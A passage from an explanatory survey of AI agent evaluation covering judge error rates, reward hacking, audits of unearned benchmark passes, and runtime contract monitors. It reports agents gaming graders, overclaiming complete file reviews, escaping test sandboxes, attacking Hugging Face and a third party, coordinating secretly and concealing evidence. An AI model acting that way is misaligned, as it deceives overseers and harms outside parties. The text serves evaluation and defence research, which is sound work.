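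The table gives the percentage of failures that each judge passed, the percentage of successes that it failed, and Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance. If p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, κ = (p − c)/(1 − c). If 80% of the runs were failures, a judge that failed every run would agree with people 80% of the time, but its κ would be 0.

| Judge and model | False passes, Microsoft set | False fails | κ | False passes, Browserbase set | False fails | κ |
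|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

The older judges passed far fewer bad runs when they used GPT-5.2, the same model as the Universal Verifier, so a good part of the Universal Verifier's improvement over their published versions comes from the model. But with GPT-5.2 they also rejected more good runs, and their κ was still lower than the Universal Verifier's, which supports the claim that the verifier's design helps too.

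There are two reasons to discount these results. The verifier's designers tuned it on the Microsoft set, so its scores there are probably inflated. On the Browserbase set, the annotators gave their final labels after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasoning. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, but before the annotators saw its output, its κ with them was 0.39, compared with 0.57 between two annotators. At that stage it also rejected 62% of the runs that they had passed. The annotators then changed 34 individual verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure, in line with the verifier.

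Some of those changes were corrections. One annotator had passed a run in which the agent found a list of maps of Brooklyn neighbourhoods but never gave it to the user. The same annotator missed that the search results showed a cheaper car than the one the agent had recommended as the cheapest. It's hard to know how many of the other changes were made in deference to a confident explanation. The false-pass rate was low under both sets of labels, at 5% against the annotators' independent labels and 4% against their revised ones.

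Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) at Apple found a similar pattern with a simpler judge in *MM-ToolSandBox*, which tests agents that work with images and software tools. A language model judges the whole run on five criteria, including side effects and accuracy, and the run must meet all five to pass. The researchers also use a state match that gives partial credit. Three experts labelled 100 runs, and the model agreed with the majority on 86. It passed 2 of the 56 runs that the majority labelled failures and rejected 12 of the 44 labelled successes, a false-fail rate of 27%. Ma and colleagues therefore describe their success rates as a lower bound. They chose this judge over two others partly because it passed the fewest bad runs.

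Human labels are also fallible. AgentRewardBench contains 1,302 web runs with expert verdicts. None of the language-model judges tested on it reached 70% precision, which means the experts had labeled more than 30% of the runs each judge passed as failures. But when one of Rosset's experts reviewed 30 runs that the collection lists as successes, 8 looked like failures. In one, the agent had to find the product pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one pictured with a phone screenshot.

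### The same runs judged by a program

When a program can check an outcome, it may do so better than a language model. Wei and colleagues had people assess 120 completed tasks, then compared their verdicts with those of a program and a language model that used the same checklist. The program's verdicts matched the human ones on 113 tasks, and the model's matched on 95. The difference was smaller on individual checklist items, with 97.3% agreement for the program and 92.2% for the model, but a single wrong item can change the verdict on a task.

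The model relied on screenshots, where a serious mistake can be barely visible. If an agent types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, the sheet may look almost the same, but a program can detect the mistake by reading the cells. In applications that involve a lot of terminal work, screenshots also show only part of the output, and the model has to guess the rest.

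This comparison favours the program, because Wei and colleagues had excluded the tasks that no program could check. A language model had also helped improve the programmed checks. It assessed 450 simpler runs and disagreed with the checks on 159. The checks were wrong in 76 cases, and an automated process repaired 68. Before these repairs, the checks agreed with people 85.2% of the time on the 120 tasks, not far above the judge's 79.2%. A model can therefore help find bugs in a checker even if its own verdicts are less reliable than the repaired checker's.

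### What judge errors do to a score

Suppose an agent succeeds in 300 of 1,000 runs, and a judge passes 22% of the failures and rejects 15% of the successes. The judge then passes 255 of the 300 successes and 154 of the 700 failures. The reported success rate is 40.9% instead of 30%, and 38% of the runs it passed were failures.

If the judge passes only 1% of the failures, there are 7 false passes instead of 154. The reported success rate is 26.2%, and fewer than 3% of the passes are false. This second judge understates the agent's success, but a user who receives only the approved work will rarely get something broken.

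In general, if s is the true success rate, p the share of failures that pass and n the share of successes that fail, then

reported rate = s(1 − n) + (1 − s)p

False passes distort the reported success rate most when success is rare. If the agent succeeded in only 10% of runs, the first judge would pass 28.3% of them, and 70% of those passes would be false. Judge errors also shrink the reported differences between agents. The true gap between these two agents is 20 points, but the reported gap is 12.6 because the formula multiplies every difference by 1 − n − p, which is 0.63 here.

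An evaluator who knows the error rates can solve the formula for s:

s = (reported rate − p) / (1 − n − p)

For the first judge, the correction (0.409 − 0.22)/0.63 recovers the true success rate of 30%. But error rates change with the tasks. WebJudge's false-pass rate was 22% on the Microsoft set and 40% on the Browserbase set. Suppose the evaluator measures 22% on one set of tasks and applies the correction to another, where the judge passes 40% of failures. The judge's output gives a success rate of 53.5%, which the evaluator corrects to 50%, although the true rate is still 30%. The accuracy of the correction therefore depends on the human labels for the tasks being evaluated.

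### A rubric grader in a product

Developers can already buy this kind of judging as part of an agent service. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the documentation for a feature in beta, describes how a developer gives an agent a task and a rubric. After the agent produces a file, a separate grader scores it on each criterion. The grader has its own context window, so the agent's earlier choices don't influence it. If the file doesn't meet the rubric, the agent receives the grader's comments and tries again, for up to three rounds by default and 20 at most. If the rubric doesn't fit the task, for example because it contradicts the description, the grader returns "failed".

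Anthropic advises developers to write criteria such as "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values" and to avoid ones like "The data looks good", which produce inconsistent scores. Developers who don't know what to write can show Claude a good example and have it turn its qualities into a rubric. A program could check for the price column, but the sample rubric for a financial model also requires growth assumptions to be "reasonable", which calls for judgment.

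Repeated grading gives a bad result more chances to pass. If each round produced another bad file and the grader had a 22% chance of passing it, independent of the other rounds, the chance of a false pass within three rounds would be 1 − 0.78³, or about 53%. With a 1% false-pass rate, it would be about 3%. In practice, the grader's errors are unlikely to be independent, and its comments may lead the agent to fix the problem. But a developer who allows 20 rounds should want a stricter grader than one who allows a single attempt.

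### Grading from the agent's report

A judge needs more evidence than the agent's own summary of what it did, even though the summary is the easiest evidence to read. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* shows why. In this September 2026 study, 12 models reviewed collections of files, such as a software team's backlog, a set of mathematical proofs and the code of a billing service. Every collection fit within the models' context windows, so an agent had no technical reason to skip a file. The instructions told the agents to report how they had scoped the review.

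The researchers used a program to record which files the agent had read, counting a file as read if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, the agents read nothing from at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. A language model then compared the agents' reports with this record. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. In total, 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading (the parts differ slightly from the total because of rounding). The share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

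Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects that the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew that someone should look again. A judge that read only the agents' reports could not tell a complete review from a false claim of one, and might well give lower marks to the agents that admitted a gap.

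Making agents more thorough did not make their reports reliable. When the researchers required six of the models to delegate parts of the work to other agents, more reviews covered every file, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading, depending on the model.

The percentages do not apply to agents' work in general. The study used only five kinds of review, which the researchers made demanding because simpler ones did not reliably lead agents to overclaim, and they developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus. But the method is a good example to follow when judging other work, because a program established what the agent had done and the language model only had to decide whether the report was consistent with it.

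### Scoring the result or the steps

The file reviews also show that a judge sometimes has to look at the agent's steps. A user who asks an agent to check every file wants every file checked, and a correct list of defects doesn't prove that the agent checked them all. For most tasks, though, the user cares about the result, and evaluators can choose whether to also score the work that led to it.

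The case for scoring steps is strongest for long tasks. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals, most of which depend on earlier ones. An agent that fails at the first subgoal and one that fails at the ninth may both finish without the required file, so an outcome check gives both a zero. Step scores show how far each agent got and whether, for example, it was bad at clicking on the right spot. They also reveal wasted steps, as in one run where Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but spent 59 consecutive steps on actions unrelated to the task. They can also catch an agent that reaches the right result by a forbidden route, like the hospital robot driving through the ward.

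But steps are harder to judge than outcomes. Before seeing the Universal Verifier's output, the annotators in the study by Rosset and colleagues agreed less about the process (κ = 0.45) than about the outcome (κ = 0.57). In OSWorld-Pro, the best language-model judge agreed with people 94.1% of the time on whether a subgoal had been completed, close to a second person's 95.6%. It did much worse on whether a subgoal was possible, scoring 61.9 against the second person's 91.6 on a 100-point scale that gives both answers equal weight. The scores were 74.7 and 94.1 on whether a step made progress. It is often unclear whether a step helps, for example when an agent adds a required feature to a program but also introduces a bug.

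Wang and colleagues avoided the first weakness by having people decide which subgoals were possible. They then counted a task as complete when the judge found that the agent had achieved all of those subgoals. But the human annotation took more than 5,000 hours, whereas the judge could assess the same runs for about $250.

A step score can also penalize an agent for solving a task in an unexpected way, or reward one for careful work that doesn't achieve the goal. One of the Browserbase annotators admitted to giving too much credit at first to runs that looked methodical but ended with the wrong answer. On WebTailBench, another set of web tasks, the Universal Verifier gave an agent built on GPT-5 a passing process score in 63.5% of runs, but scored it as achieving the user's goal in only 39.9%. Some of those failures were due to blocked pages or sold-out products, which is useful to know when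 improving the agent but doesn't help a customer who needed the product.

For this reason, a good process score shouldn't make up for a failed outcome in a reported success rate. If a step matters in its own right, such as reading every file or asking before a purchase, the evaluator can make it a condition of success. Scores for other steps are better used to diagnose failures. Rewarding an agent for those steps during training raises separate problems.

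## When the agent satisfies the check but not the intention

Most of the false passes described so far were accidents in which a checker or judge misread ordinary work. An agent can also pass by finding a way around the task, which is called specification gaming. When the written goal is a reward, researchers usually call this reward hacking.

In a well-known example from 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent they had trained to maximize its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players score by hitting targets along the course, not by finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It kept crashing into other boats and catching fire, but still scored about 20% more than human players.

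### Taking the first thing that passes

The agent in the boat race didn't need any intention to cheat. It searched for behaviour that scored well, and circling the lagoon scored well. The same can happen when an agent tries one approach after another until something passes a test. If each attempt has a chance h of solving the task and a chance e of exploiting the check, and the agent stops at the first pass, the share of passes that are unearned is

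e / (h + e)

Suppose 10% of attempts solve the task and another 2% pass by exploiting the check. Then one in six passes comes from the exploit. If the task gets harder and only 1% of attempts solve it, while the exploit rate stays at 2%, two in three passes come from the exploit.

More attempts produce more passes, but the share that use the exploit stays the same. With ten attempts, an agent passes the easier task in 72% of runs, including 12% in which it uses the exploit. It passes the harder task in 26% of runs, including 17.5% in which it uses the exploit. Without the exploit, it would pass the harder task less than 10% of the time, so most of its score on that task comes from the flaw in the check.

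Real attempts aren't independent, and an agent has some choice about where to look. But this simple model predicts that gaming will increase when honest work gets harder, even if the loopholes stay the same, and researchers can test this.

### More honest work, same shortcuts

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models, none newer than Claude Opus 4.5, for exploits in multi-step jobs such as searching logs and speeding up programs. A grader outside the agent's workspace recomputed the correct result, and separate rules searched the record of the run for exploits, so a run could be correct and still count as an exploit. In one case, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain IDs from a large log, which takes about eight tool calls. It found an answer file that the task had not mentioned and copied the IDs from it in two calls.

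On the standard tasks, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The hard versions had the same shortcuts but more data and tighter limits, and successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models exploited the hard versions more often. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The second increase is too small to be significant by itself, but the pattern across models fits the prediction.

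Training may make this worse, because rewarding an agent for passing a check reinforces exploits as well as solutions. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and pretraining data. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on examples, had an exploit rate of 0.6%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, had a rate of 13.9%. The models' later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

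### Audits of runs that passed

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, September 2026) starts with 3,810 runs that had passed one of five benchmarks. It calls a pass *unearned* if the work doesn't show the ability that the task is supposed to test. An unearned pass is also a *violation* if the record shows a concrete way around the task, a knowing choice to use it, and a connection to the grade. For example, one agent wrote the seven required tests but put them in a new file, although the rubric required an existing one. That pass was unearned but not a violation. Another agent committed a violation by downloading the original project's version of the file it was supposed to write.

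Language models made these decisions, and a second model challenged each verdict. Two of the researchers also labelled 39 runs as legitimate, unearned or a violation. They agreed on 31, and the models' verdicts matched theirs on all 31. They disagreed on the other 8, which suggests that people also find the boundaries hard to draw.

On SWE-bench Pro, the coding benchmark that OpenAI had recommended and then dropped, the violation rate rose steeply and then fell sharply. Claude Opus 4.7 had a violation on 24% of 49 tasks, and Anthropic's later Fable 5 had one on 73% of them. On another set of 104 tasks, the rate rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The rate fell mostly because fewer agents copied the solution from the project's version history.

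Part of the drop comes from how the rate is calculated. If a model stops exploiting a task that it can't solve, it fails the task, and the task is no longer counted. But this explains little of the drop, because Fable 5's rate was still 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed. Luo and colleagues do not conclude that the newer models are better behaved, because they had not ensured that the version history and the internet were equally accessible in every test.

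Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, used a broader definition of a bad pass. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the airline and retail tasks in τ-bench. A success counted as *corrupt* if the agent violated any of six conditions:

- It followed the company's policy.
- It described the policy correctly.
- It had done what it claimed to have done.
- It reported data accurately.
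- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered the customer's questions.

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and domain. In retail, Mistral-Large-3's success rate fell from 68% to 16% when only clean successes counted. Kimi-K2-Thinking's fell from 61% to 27%, which put it ahead of Mistral. GPT-5 judged all the runs, including its own. Cao and colleagues reviewed the 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain by hand and confirmed about 95% of them, but this doesn't show how many violations GPT-5 missed.

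Many of these successes probably did not involve gaming the check. An agent that miscalculates a refund makes a mistake that the checker doesn't look for, but the mistake doesn't help it pass. Some successes were also flukes of the test, because the simulated customer sometimes ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed a change, before the agent could make it.

### Why the rates differ so much

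*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) found far less gaming. It gave 14 models 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours and ran each model eight times on each task. Only 38 of the 2,912 runs (1.3%) contained an attempt to exploit the evaluation. Language models read every run, and people checked each attempt before it counted.

| Source | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
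| Cole and colleagues | An attempted exploit whose purpose is clear from the agent's commands, even if it failed | All runs | 1.3% |
| Thaman | An exploit detected by fixed rules, even if the answer was correct | All runs on standard tasks | 0% to 13.9%, by model |
| Luo and colleagues | A confirmed violation in at least one passing run | SWE-bench Pro tasks passed | 0% to 73%, by model |
| Cao and colleagues | A violation of any of six conditions, deliberate or not | Runs that passed | 27% to 78%, by model and domain |

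The definitions account for some of the difference. A wrong statement about baggage rules makes a success corrupt in the τ-bench study, but not in any of the others. Cole and colleagues were especially strict and left out 11 borderline cases, such as one in which an agent measured its progress with an edited copy of the checker.

The exploit rate also depends on the denominator. In the harder of the two worked cases, the agent used the exploit in 17.5% of all its runs but 67% of the runs that passed. Counting tasks instead of runs can raise the figure further, because a task counts as a violation if even one of several attempts contains one.

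Finally, some tests offer more opportunities for gaming than others. For example, an agent can copy a fix from the version history only if it has access to that history. Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that o3 gamed 30.4% of its runs on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another, possibly because it could see the scoring function in the first set. Such opportunities are common in well-known tests. An automated audit described in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving a single task.

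None of these rates can therefore serve as a general estimate of how often agents game their instructions. Comparing models on the same tasks under the same conditions is more informative.

### Three time horizons for one model

Gaming can make a headline score almost meaningless. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR says a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids.

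| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, so it measures what the model achieved by permitted means. This may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

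METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. Because the model cheated, the test was a worse guide to its ability than that other evidence.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

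noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports METR's finding that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents had developed a cheat for the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats. The attack on an outside company was therefore part of an effort to pass the test. An agent that looks for anything that passes has a reason to study the check, and the check's writers may not have thought to forbid every way of studying it.

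OpenAI and Anthropic, which had similar incidents, blamed much of the trouble on operational mistakes that left agents with internet access and on tasks that were too hard or impossible. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes one such case from January, in which Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target in a hacking exercise unreachable and could no longer complete the task. It tried to abort, but misconfigured test software prevented this. The model then escaped the test environment and broke into a third party's machine, continuing until it ran out of its allotted computation.

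In the search model, an impossible task has h = 0, so every pass is an exploit, however rare exploits are. We would therefore expect impossible tasks to have this effect, though the companies also have an interest in an explanation that makes the incidents look like faults in the test setup. Impossible tasks don't explain why the agent went on to attack a real system instead of stopping, and Anthropic itself called the incidents serious and its models' reasoning biased.

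### A fault in the specification or in the agent

One view is that gaming is the evaluator's fault, because the task as written doesn't match what the designer wanted. If a benchmark leaves the solution in the version history and the instructions don't mention it, an agent that looks there is doing what many programmers would do. Thaman found some support for this view in the models' written reasoning. In 72% of exploits by models with visible reasoning, the model gave an explicit rationale, typically presenting the shortcut as a sensible way to save time.

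The opposing view is that a competent agent should recognize what the user obviously wants. A user who asks for a faster program, for example, doesn't want the agent to change the timer. The results on identical tasks support this view. All 13 models had the same loopholes available, but two never used one on the standard versions, so a flaw in the test can't explain the difference between models.

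Researchers can test whether gaming comes from the agent or the test by changing one at a time. If they give different models the same tasks, any difference in gaming comes from the models. If they keep the same model and close a loophole or state a rule, any difference comes from the test. METR believes that prompts and the wording of tasks also affect cheating rates. The fall from 73% to 11% on SWE-bench Pro doesn't show whether the agent or the test was responsible, because both the model and the test conditions may have changed.

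Breaking a stated rule is stronger evidence against the agent than using a loophole that nobody mentioned. ITPro reports that in the incidents at OpenAI, agents left messages for one another on outside websites although their instructions did not allow it. Concealment is even stronger evidence, because an unclear instruction gives an agent no reason to hide what it did. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

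The available evidence suggests that gaming depends on both the specification and the model. Loopholes make it possible, and models differ in how readily they exploit them. Even with a perfect specification, a system could still have learned a different goal in training. METR warns that if future models show much less visible misbehavior, they may have learned to avoid detection, so a low rate of gaming is not always reassuring.

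### Repairs that worked

Closing loopholes is easier than changing a model, and it can work well. Thaman restricted access to files, protected the grader, randomized intermediate results and checked each step. Together these measures cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, and no single measure achieved more than about half of that reduction. The success rate barely changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after), so the agents evidently didn't need the loopholes to complete most of the tasks.

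*Hidden tests* stop an agent from tailoring its work to the cases it can see. In seven of the OWE-Bench runs, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote special shortcuts for the public test functions, and all seven failed the hidden checks. Across the 21 tasks where Cole and colleagues could compare visible and hidden scores, models scored an average of 18 points higher on the visible cases. Some of that gap is unintentional overfitting, and for some tasks the hidden cases were deliberately different. Hidden tests also have to follow from the task description, or they will reject correct work, as they did in the benchmarks that OpenAI audited.

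An *isolated grader* runs where the agent can't change it. In OWE-Bench, the grader worked from its own clean copy of the checking code, and no attempt to tamper with it raised a score. Isolation doesn't help when the submitted work is itself the exploit. In ten runs on a design task, agents submitted stored copies of the public examples, and six of these submissions earned some credit. Cole and colleagues found the copies by reading the runs and set their scores to zero.

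A repaired task also needs new attempts, because replaying the old exploit can miss other leaks. Luo and colleagues removed a leaked solution from one task's version history and replayed the recorded exploit, which no longer worked. But another readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere, and an agent found it in one of seven new attempts. After they removed that copy, four new attempts from each of two models produced one legitimate pass and no leaks. In another task, they had to block internet access, after which only one of nine attempts succeeded. They repaired only three tasks, so it is unclear how well the method would work across a whole benchmark.

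Evaluators can also recheck recorded passes. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* by rerunning the original grader on the saved work, tracing where the answers came from, comparing the agent's claims with the outcome, and repeating the task five times. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, cleared all four checks. The other 65 were not all gamed, because a pass can also fail a check if the grader can't run on the saved files or if the result changes too much between runs.

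Tracing the answers catches an agent that types in a plausible number without calculating it. It can miss an agent that makes up the number and has a script print it, because the number then appears to come from a calculation. To catch that, the evaluator has to recompute the answer from the original data.

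## Monitoring the agent while it works

Hidden tests and isolated graders run after the agent has finished. By then, the agent may have issued the wrong refund or sent cancellation notices to a dozen people. A *runtime monitor* compares a run with its specification during the run, so it can stop an action before it takes effect. This matters more when the effect is harder to undo.

| Kind of effect | Example | What undoing it takes |
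|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The agent files an email in the wrong folder | One step that affects nobody else |
| Costly to reverse | The agent deletes a series of meetings | Someone rebuilds the series and explains the notices |
| Irreversible | The agent sends a confidential file to a client | Nothing, once the client has read it |

A check at the end is usually enough for reversible effects, but only a check before the action helps with irreversible ones. A reversible effect can also become irreversible during a run. For example, a wrong price on a website is easy to correct until somebody buys at that price.

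### Verdicts on an unfinished run

A rule written in temporal logic applies to a whole run, but the monitor has only the part so far, so it gives one of three verdicts. The rule is *satisfied* if it will hold however the run continues, *violated* if it will fail however the run continues, and *open* if the answer depends on what happens next. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) splits "open" into two verdicts, according to whether the rule would hold if the run stopped there.

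Suppose a customer-service agent may not issue a refund before it has confirmed the customer's identity:

(¬refund U confirmed) ∨ G ¬refund

The first half covers runs in which the confirmation comes before any refund, and the second covers runs without a refund. Here is the rule over five tool calls:

| Call | What the agent tries | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the order | The tool finds it | Open |
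| 2 | Check identity | The date of birth doesn't match | Open |
| 3 | Refund $40 | The monitor blocks the call | Violated if the call ran; open once blocked |
| 4 | Check identity again | The details match | Satisfied |
| 5 | Refund $40 | The tool pays the refund | Satisfied |

The monitor checks the third call before the tool runs. The call would issue a refund without a confirmation, and no later event could correct that, so the monitor rejects the call and removes it from the record of the run.

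One weakness of the rule is that it can no longer fail after the fourth call. The formula requires only one confirmation before the first refund, so if the customer then requests a refund on somebody else's order, the monitor allows it. The rule would also be too weak if "confirmed" were true whenever the agent called the identity tool, because the failed check in the second call would then have satisfied it.

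### Prohibitions and obligations

A "never" rule fails at a particular event, and a monitor that evaluates each call in advance can prevent that event. "Eventually" goals are harder. Suppose the agent must send the customer a message after every refund:

G (refund → F message)

If a rule requires the agent to send a message after paying a refund, the agent can't violate it before the session ends, because even after a hundred other calls it could still send the message. At the end of the session, ContrAgent, the monitor that Xiao and colleagues built, reminds the agent of anything outstanding and records a failure if the agent still doesn't do it.

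With a deadline, the rule can fail during the run. If the message has to come within two calls, the formula is

G (refund → (X message ∨ X X message))

and a second call without a message violates it. The monitor can reject that call and tell the agent what it owes, but it can't make the agent send the message. The operator X also counts the agent's actions rather than minutes, so a deadline in minutes needs a clock reading as an extra term.

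### Preconditions, postconditions and assumptions

Programmers often attach conditions to individual operations. In *design by contract*, which Bertrand Meyer developed for conventional software, a *precondition* must hold before an operation runs and a *postcondition* must hold afterwards. A refund tool might have the preconditions that the amount is positive and the payment method is valid, and the postcondition that it has returned a confirmation number.

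Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, adapts preconditions and postconditions to agents. The preconditions become the evidence and authority an agent needs before it acts. The postcondition becomes a set of acceptable outcomes, which can include handing the case to a person. Song also separates missing evidence from a negative finding. If a search of the fraud records succeeds and finds nothing, the customer may have no history of fraud, depending on how complete the records are. If the database times out, the agent has learned nothing about the customer and should stop or refer the case. A monitor that treats both results as "no fraud" would allow refunds it should hold back. The paper presents a design method with worked examples but no benchmark results.

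Another kind of contract pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee by the agent. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorization information, and the guarantee is that the agent keeps refunds within the authorized limit. A completed run complies if the guarantee holds or the assumption fails, which helps separate the agent's errors from those of the systems around it. During a live run, ContrAgent blocks events that permanently violate either the assumption or the guarantee, so a fault in the policy service doesn't exempt the agent from the refund limit.

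### What ContrAgent caught and missed

In ContrAgent, a language model drafts contracts from a policy document and people review them. A program then checks every tool call against the contracts without using a model. It has a fixed set of tests, which cover things such as which tool the agent is calling, whether an argument matches a pattern, and how many calls the agent has made.

Xiao and colleagues tested it on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven domains where written procedures permit some requests and forbid others. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash.

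| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

With a weaker model, the share of forbidden tasks that the prompt blocked fell to 45%, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. The weaker agent completed only 68% of the permitted tasks under ContrAgent, because a monitor can't make an agent more capable.

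The contracts are probably less effective than the 98% suggests. They caught 75.1% of 5,435 recorded runs in which agents had broken a procedure. Correcting every reading of the most influential test raised this only to 75.4%, and Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining misses to rules that the contracts didn't cover. Two of the three researchers also work at Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent.

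How often an agent succeeds without breaking rules depends heavily on which rules count. On τ²-bench, Claude 3.7 reached the right final state in all four runs on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but on every one of those tasks it broke a rule in at least one run. This was mostly due to a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, Claude 3.7 succeeded in all four runs with no violations on 59%, 26% and 19% of tasks in the three domains.

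Like the hospital robot's delivery formula, the contracts miss any effect that their vocabulary has no term for. If the refund tool closes the customer's account and no test checks the account's status, the run can still satisfy every contract. Xiao and colleagues found a related gap on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants an attacker's instructions in the emails and web pages an agent reads. In 82% of the successful attacks that ContrAgent missed, the agent made no malicious tool call. In some of these, it did the damage in its written reply. Other monitors read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, but someone still has to decide what those monitors should look for.

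### Checking a plan before the first call

Checking one call at a time can also let an agent reach a dead end. Suppose the rules allow an airline agent to cancel a passenger's seat but forbid the replacement booking. The monitor can block the booking, but by then the passenger has already lost the original seat.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write its plan as a small program before it calls any tool. In the paper's example, the plan looks up a reservation, works out how long ago the passenger booked, and cancels if that was within 24 hours. The airline also requires a check that the passenger hasn't already flown part of the trip. A verifier examines every branch of the plan, finds one that cancels without this check, and returns the error so that the agent can revise the plan. The verifier also checks that every call meets its tool's precondition and that the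 plan can't get stuck. Unlike the refund formula, the rules link the check to the cancellation by comparing reservation numbers, so a check on one reservation doesn't authorize the cancellation of another.

A monitor still checks each call during the run, because the agent may depart from its plan. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent can use the plan to see which options remain.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models. With Claude Opus 4.6, it completed 88.0% of airline tasks and 90.4% of retail tasks without a violation, against 56.0% and 46.5% for the best alternatives. No model violated any specification under Soteria, but the monitor blocks the same violations that the study counts, so this result doesn't show that the specifications were right. The researchers corrected some specifications and added others while auditing the results.

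The absence of violations also depends more on the monitor than on the proofs. Without the monitor, GPT-5.4-mini still committed 12 violations in 50 airline tasks when working from verified plans. Soteria's benefits also varied by task. On long jobs involving files and documents, Opus finished 30.2% with no safeguards and 18.6% with Soteria, although only 11.6% of the runs without safeguards were both successful and free of violations. In the airline tasks, where the agent writes a new plan at every conversation turn, Soteria raised the cost per task from $0.32 to $0.80.

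Verification can miss problems if the tools' descriptions are wrong or incomplete. If the refund tool's contract omits that the tool closes accounts, a plan that closes one by accident can pass verification. The monitor aborts the run if a result violates the tool's postcondition, but by then the tool has already acted.

### Limits on resources and time

Some runs go wrong because the agents don't stop. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a case from late 2025 in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. The paper's contracts limit tokens, tool calls, rounds of work, money and time, and also set criteria for success. A run ends as fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated from outside. Without the time limit, a run still in progress could never be shown to fail the requirement that "the agent eventually finishes", because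 it might still finish later.

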